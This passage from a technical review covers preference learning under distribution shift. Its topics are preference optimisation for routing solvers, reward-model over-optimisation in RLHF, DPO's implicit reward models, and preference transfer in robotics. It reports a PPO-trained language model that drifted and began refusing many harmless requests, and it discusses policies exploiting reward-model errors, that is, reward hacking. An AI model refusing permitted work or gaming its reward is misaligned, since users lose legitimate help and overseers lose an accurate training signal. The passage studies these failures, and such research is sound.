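Fine-tuning PO with local search, by contrast, used only problems of the original size. In orienteering, it improved PO's gap with 100 stops from −0.38% to −0.45% but increased the gap on all three larger sizes, for example from 56.04% to 58.46% with 500 stops. The fine-tuned solver thus did better on the training distribution but transferred slightly worse, which is visible because Pan and colleagues reported it separately in their zero-shot test.

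These results are consistent with Pan and colleagues' measurements. Pan and colleagues changed the layout of problems in which every stop is compulsory, while Zhang and colleagues mostly changed the size, and the clearest failures they found were on problems where the solver chooses which stops to visit. PO may well be harmless or helpful when the layout changes and harmful when the size changes. But a method that removed the general cause of overfitting should not make a solver so much worse on larger orienteering problems.

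### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would be to train the same network on the same uniform maps with several learning signals, each differing from the next in one respect.

| Learning signal | What it would test |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE with the group-mean baseline | The starting point |
| REINFORCE with GRPO's normalised rewards | Whether removing the scale of the rewards is enough |
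| PO with the exponential function | Whether it helps to discard the spacing between tours as well |
| PO with the Bradley-Terry model | Whether it helps to shrink updates for pairs the policy already ranks correctly |
| PO with pairs weighted by difference in length | Whether restoring the size of the difference undoes any benefit |

If normalised rewards matched PO's results on clustered maps, comparisons would not be necessary. PO's gains with Pointerformer, which already normalised its rewards, suggest that normalisation doesn't explain all of PO's benefit. But Pan and colleagues did not test Pointerformer on unfamiliar layouts, so its transfer with PO is unknown.

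A comparison on clustered maps should also use solvers that perform equally well on uniform ones. In Pan and colleagues' training curves, POMO reached an average tour length of 7.785 after 400 epochs with PO, but needed up to 1,600 with REINFORCE. Checkpoints saved at those two points would both have an optimality gap of about 0.3% on uniform maps. If their gaps on clustered maps were also equal, PO would only be a faster way to train the same kind of solver. A smaller gap for the PO checkpoint on clustered maps would be evidence that it overfits less.

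One matched pair could mislead, because the REINFORCE copy would have trained on four times as many uniform maps, and the extra training might make a solver more specialised. A safer comparison would use copies saved throughout both runs and plot each copy's gap on clustered maps against its gap on uniform maps. The points from both methods should fall along the same curve if PO only speeds up training, but PO's points should lie below REINFORCE's if PO reduces overfitting.

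Clustered maps may also be harder to solve for reasons unrelated to overfitting. To account for this, the experimenters could also train each method on clustered maps and compare its uniform-trained and cluster-trained solvers on the same clustered test maps. The difference would show how much worse a solver performs when trained on the wrong distribution.

Every solver would need the same augmentation, reference solutions and amount of tuning. The test layouts should include clusters, stripes and rings, since explosion, grid and implosion maps barely worsen a REINFORCE solver's results on the TSP. The main obstacle is the time needed for repeated runs. An epoch of TSP training took Pan and colleagues about nine minutes, so a full run of 2,000 epochs takes about 12.5 days. Five runs of each of the five methods would take more than 300 days on one machine like theirs, although smaller maps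 or shorter runs would reduce this considerably.

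## Learned preferences in control and language models under shift

Comparisons of summaries or robot movements, unlike comparisons of tour length, usually come from people or from a simulated judge that stands in for them. A reward model fitted to these comparisons is a second network that can overfit. It may correctly rank outputs like those in its training data but misrank others, and the policy then trains towards the wrong target.

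### How a policy finds the errors

A reward model learns from pairs of outputs produced by a policy. Those pairs determine how the model ranks similar outputs, but they hardly constrain its scores for very different ones. As the policy improves, it produces outputs that are rare or absent in the pairs, so the model's scores become less reliable.

Selecting outputs by their reward-model scores worsens the effect of errors in those scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that output quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the score is the quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 outputs then averages 2.50 above the mean in score but only 1.25 above it in quality. If the outputs are less familiar and the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the average score of the selected output rises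 to 5.58 above the mean, and its average quality falls to 0.56 above the mean.

Choosing from more outputs still improves quality slightly in this example, but it lowers quality if a few terrible outputs get the highest scores. If one output in 1,000 is such an error, the best-scoring of 16 is terrible 1.6% of the time, and the best-scoring of 5,000 is terrible 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples far more than 16 outputs, and when it finds one of these errors, it makes the bad output more common. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in 2022 under the name over-optimisation. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a growing gap between the learned reward and the true one.

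A reward model can also seem accurate only because it has been used with a single policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They alternated between training a policy and training a reward model on comparisons of short clips of the policy's behaviour, made by a simulated judge with access to the true reward. They then froze the reward model, used it to train a new policy from scratch, and scored that policy by the true reward.

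McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, up to 8 million steps, with the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policy, but new policies trained with the learned reward model performed worse. After 8 million steps, the clips mostly showed high-reward movement, whereas after 1 million they covered a wider range. The researchers suggest that the reward model overfitted to good movement and gave poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out moving badly. They saw no clear effect of longer training in simpler grid tasks.

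In one of those grid tasks, the agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the clips showed little of the outer room, and some reward models wrongly gave places in it very high scores. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the experimenters averaged the scores of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The five models' errors differ most where they lack data, so averaging lowers the highest false scores.

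Training on numerical rewards doesn't prevent this problem. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward, using data from an expert's behaviour. In two small grid environments, policies trained on the learned reward and on the true reward had almost identical returns. But the learned reward relied on a misleading feature, and in a changed environment it would have led an agent to an object that destroys the goal, giving a return of zero. In both studies, the training data covered too little of what later policies do.

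*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects an imperfect reward function with feedback. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, though, performance deteriorated when a new policy trained for many more steps than were used during the repair. The paper recommends using the same number of steps for the repair and for training new policies.

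### Human feedback on unfamiliar prompts

Early studies of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mostly tested language models on the same kind of prompts they had trained on. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles as well. They used GPT-4 to compare the model's summaries with reference summaries.

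The study compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained a model on example summaries. RLHF trained the SFT model further, using PPO to maximise the score from a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. Best-of-16 generated 16 summaries with the SFT model and kept the one that the same reward model scored highest.

Best-of-16 did best on both posts and articles, followed by RLHF and then SFT, but all three did worse on articles than on posts by a similar amount. RLHF therefore produced a better summariser than SFT, but there is little sign that it was less specialised in Reddit posts. PO's results on clustered TSP maps followed the same pattern.

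The reward model transferred well in this experiment. It matched human choices on 75.8% of pairs for posts and 71.6% for articles. People agree with each other less often about the articles, so the reward model may not have got worse. Best-of-16 doesn't change the SFT model's weights, so its advantage over SFT must come from using the reward model to select samples.

RLHF had a clearer advantage in a second task, following instructions. On a moderately different set of instructions, its performance fell about as much as SFT's, although its win rate in direct comparisons with the SFT model rose by about 3.5 points. On instructions with several connected steps, RLHF's performance fell much less than SFT's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows with the size of the shift, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one test set.

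These experiments can't show that the comparisons caused the better transfer, because RLHF also trains a policy on its own answers, while SFT trains it on answers from another source. Hou and colleagues found that this difference explained much of the advantage that models trained with verifiable rewards had over SFT models.

RLHF also made the model's answers less varied. When each model wrote 16 summaries of each post, the RLHF model's were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. A stronger penalty for drifting from the SFT model reduced both quality and variety, although it should have preserved variety. Varied outputs are one possible reason PO transfers better in routing, but RLHF did well on unfamiliar instructions and made summaries less varied. However, these measurements come from the finished models,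 so variety early in training might still help.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on the generalization error of policies trained with RLHF, assuming a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training samples, so four times as many samples halve it. Like Garcin and colleagues' limit for games, it doesn't cover a change in the source of the data, for example from Reddit posts to news articles.

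### The reward model inside DPO

A policy trained with DPO implies a reward for each answer, and researchers call this an implicit reward model. They can test it like an explicit one, by checking how often it gives the better of two new answers the higher reward.

Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models using three language models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward model on one set of comparisons and tested them on that set and five others. The explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of experiments on new pairs from the training set, but in over 90% on the other sets. The implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. It also did worse when they changed only the prompts, or only the model that wrote the answers.

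A small loss of accuracy can matter if the reward model labels data for further training. In iterative DPO, the policy generates new answers, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on those rankings. The table shows how often a 2-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4 on a set of instructions, after a correction for answer length.

| Reward model that labels the new answers | Before DPO | After ordinary DPO | After one more round | After two more rounds |
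|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

With the explicit model's labels, the extra rounds added 3.8 points. With the implicit model's labels they added only 1.0.

#### Why the implicit model does worse

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. Writing a good answer is often harder than recognising one, but this result suggests that the difficulty doesn't explain the lower accuracy of implicit models, which use the same network for both tasks. The researchers trained language models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes around a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared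 with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it never wrote a valid route.

Razin and colleagues argue instead that the implicit model depends too much on exact wording. The simplest case has answers of one token and freezes every part of the language model except the last layer. This layer has a separate list of weights $U_y$ for each token $y$, which it multiplies by the network's representation $h$ of the prompt to get the token's score. If $U_y^0$ are the weights before training, the implied rewards of two answers differ by

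$$\beta\big[(U_{y_1}-U_{y_1}^0)-(U_{y_2}-U_{y_2}^0)\big]\cdot h$$

DPO changes only the weights of tokens that appear as answers in its training pairs. If neither $y_1$ nor $y_2$ appeared there, the implicit reward model gives them equal rewards and cannot rank them. An explicit reward model applies the same weights $w$ to a representation of each prompt and answer together, $r=w\cdot h_{x,y}$. If training raises its score for "yes", its score for "certainly" rises too, provided the two answers have similar representations.

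With longer answers, the implicit model can do worse than chance. The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position sum to one, so raising the probability of one word can lower that of another with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four hand-written answers of each type. Both models ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the explicit model still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit model ranked about 2% correctly.

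They then used a large collection of chat comparisons and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models were generally more accurate on answers that had been paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On mathematics and programming, which were new subjects, the implicit models did equally well or better. This doesn't fit easily with the results of Lin and colleagues, whose explicit models were more accurate on nearly all unfamiliar data. Lin and colleagues' data sets may have differed mainly in wording, but their tests included a change from Reddit posts to news articles, which also changes the subject.

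PO also has an implicit reward, $\alpha\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)$. The problem with wording is much less likely to arise in a routing solver, because POMO has no separate weights for each city. It uses the same matrices to compute every city's key from its embedding, so an update on one map also changes the scores of cities on new maps. The language-model results are therefore weak evidence against PO, though they show that a method can fit its comparisons perfectly and still rank new outputs badly.

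### DPO compared with online training

An implicit reward model's accuracy on other models' answers doesn't determine how good its own answers are. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) tested the models' own answers. They started from one SFT model, again based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and trained it on preferences about following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

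Besides PPO and DPO, the comparison also includes two relatives of DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from labels that mark single answers as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO combines imitation of the preferred answer with a term that separates that answer from the rejected one, and it uses no reference model. PPO is the only online method of the four, because it trains on answers the model writes during training, using scores from a reward model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered instead of refusing.

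| Method | Requests like those in training | BeaverTails (unfamiliar) | DataAdvisor (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

The SFT model was trained without safety examples, so its results don't show that imitation transfers badly. Best-of-16 has the same limitation because it can only choose from the SFT model's answers. If all 16 comply with a harmful request, even a perfect reward model can't select a refusal.

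The other four methods learned from the same kind of preferences but transferred very differently. KTO made slightly fewer mistakes than PPO on familiar requests but 17 times as many on DataAdvisor. PPO, which maximises a numerical reward, had about the same error rate on DataAdvisor as DPO, which doesn't use one. Learning from preferences therefore doesn't guarantee good transfer, and a method that maximises a reward can also transfer well. Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO's imitation term may explain its poor transfer.

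No method was best on every measure. DPO kept more of its factual accuracy than PPO on all three sets of unfamiliar prompts, but PPO kept more of its conciseness on two of the three. The conciseness results are less reliable because the judgments of the language model used to evaluate answers matched people's only 63% of the time on conciseness, compared with 78% on factual accuracy and 98% on accepting harmful requests.

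As in glucose monitoring, the learned reward was useful only up to a certain amount of optimisation. When the PPO policy drifted too far from the SFT model, it began to refuse many harmless requests, so the experimenters adjusted the drift penalty to prevent this.

### Carrying preferences to a new robot task

The strongest claims for transfer from preferences come from robotics. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use human comparisons from some tasks, such as closing a drawer and pressing a button, to train a robot on another, such as opening a door. They call this zero-shot because people provide no comparisons on the new task. The policy still practises on that task, so this isn't zero-shot in the sense of the routing tests.

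PrefO2O works in four steps:

1. People compare 100 pairs of short clips from each source task. In most experiments there are two or three source tasks.
2. A network called the encoder turns each clip into a list of numbers, and a second network compresses the difference between the two clips in a pair. Training makes these differences look statistically similar across tasks while still showing which clip people preferred. A reward model learns from the encoded clips at the same time.
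3. On the new task, the program pairs up clips of the policy's own attempts. It matches these pairs with labelled pairs from the source tasks, using a method called optimal transport that looks for similar patterns of distances. A weighted vote of the matched labels gives each new pair a label.
4. The new labels update the reward model, with less weight on doubtful ones. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains the policy on the resulting reward.

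For instance, a human preference for a direct approach to the drawer handle can become a preference for a direct approach to the door. Wang and colleagues found that the compressed differences related most strongly to progress towards the object, less to the directness of the path, and least to smoothness.

In simulation, PrefO2O learned faster and performed better than the other methods for transferring preferences. When the source tasks used a different robot, PrefO2O's performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points, while that of an earlier method, PEARL, deteriorated badly. When transferred to a physical arm, the trained PrefO2O policies stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL.

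#### Beating the true reward

PrefO2O sometimes also outperformed SAC trained on the true reward of the new task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the head start from its pretrained encoder and reward model. That explanation makes sense when PrefO2O is compared with methods that must learn a reward model from scratch, but it is less convincing for SAC, which has the true reward from the beginning. PrefO2O doesn't carry over a policy, so both policies apparently start untrained.

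Another possible explanation is that the learned reward is easier to learn from, perhaps because it rewards partial progress more gradually. To test this, the experimenters could train SAC on the true reward plus a bonus for progress. If it then performed as well as the policy trained on the learned reward, the design of the reward would matter more than the use of human comparisons.

The experimenters also removed parts of PrefO2O one at a time. Removing the encoder and the compressed representation of differences, so that the program matched raw movements instead, lowered performance most consistently. Without the pretrained reward model, learning was slower at first but caught up later on several tasks. Down-weighting doubtful labels mattered most in stacking and walking, where the source tasks shared little with the crucial movements.

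These results suggest that the shared representation makes the old comparisons usable on a new task, and that the pretrained reward model mainly saves time. The comparisons carry information about what people want, but the policy learns how to do it by practicing on the new task. Similarly, a routing solver could be trained on clustered maps, where it could use tour length directly and would not need transferred preferences.

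### Comparisons that choose a goal

Forward-backward representations, learned from reward-free exploration data, let an agent follow a new reward function given a code $z$ for that function. Yang and colleagues search for the $z$ that best explains a set of comparisons between clips, rather than computing it from the true reward.

Let $\bar B_1$ and $\bar B_2$ be the averages of the backward representation over two clips. If the reward is a weighted sum of the entries of $B$, and training has kept those entries uncorrelated and equal in scale, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

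$$p(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\sigma\big(z\cdot(\bar B_1-\bar B_2)\big)$$

The code $z$ has at most a few hundred numbers, while a reward model is usually a network with many more weights to fit to the same comparisons. With the representation frozen, the loss is also convex in $z$, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

Yang and colleagues also tested a version that keeps training the representations on the exploration log while it searches for $z$. The next table shows average returns over four tasks for both versions and for five earlier methods that learn from comparisons and a fixed log. Each method had 2,000 comparisons, which a program generated from the true returns.

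| Simulated body | Best earlier method | Frozen representation | Fine-tuned representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Two-legged walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point moving to a goal | 338 | 69 | 571 |

(The paper prints 344.7 for the frozen version on the cheetah, but its four task scores average 424.)

The frozen version uses comparisons only to choose $z$. It more than doubles the best earlier score on the walker, so the pretrained representation must account for much of that improvement. But it does very badly on the moving point, and fine-tuning improves results on all four bodies.

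The number of comparisons matters much less. In a related test on the four-legged robot, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained representations with a reward model fitted to the comparisons, which scored 537 on the cheetah and 714 on the four-legged robot. Leaving out the reward model therefore helped, but the version with one still beat every earlier method on both.

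Another test compared the fine-tuned agent with agents that computed $z$ from true rewards. The fine-tuned agent scored higher than the best of those agents on the cheetah (645 against 626) and the four-legged robot (826 against 619), but lower on the walker (699 against 720) and the moving point (501 against 671).

The agents with true rewards used them only to compute $z$, without further training, so the higher scores don't show that comparisons are better than rewards. A fair test would also fine-tune an agent with true rewards. When the experimenters fitted a reward model to comparisons and used it only to compute $z$ for two walker tasks, returns were much lower than with the true reward. The fitted model's scores clustered in the middle of the range and understated the difference between good and bad states.

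Comparisons couldn't make up for poor coverage in the exploration log. The fine-tuned agent scored only 6 with 2,000 comparisons on the bottom right goal, one of the moving point's four, though it scored 927 on the top left goal. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score to the log's few visits to the bottom right corner and to the limited information in short clips. Even the best agent with the true reward scored only 236 there.
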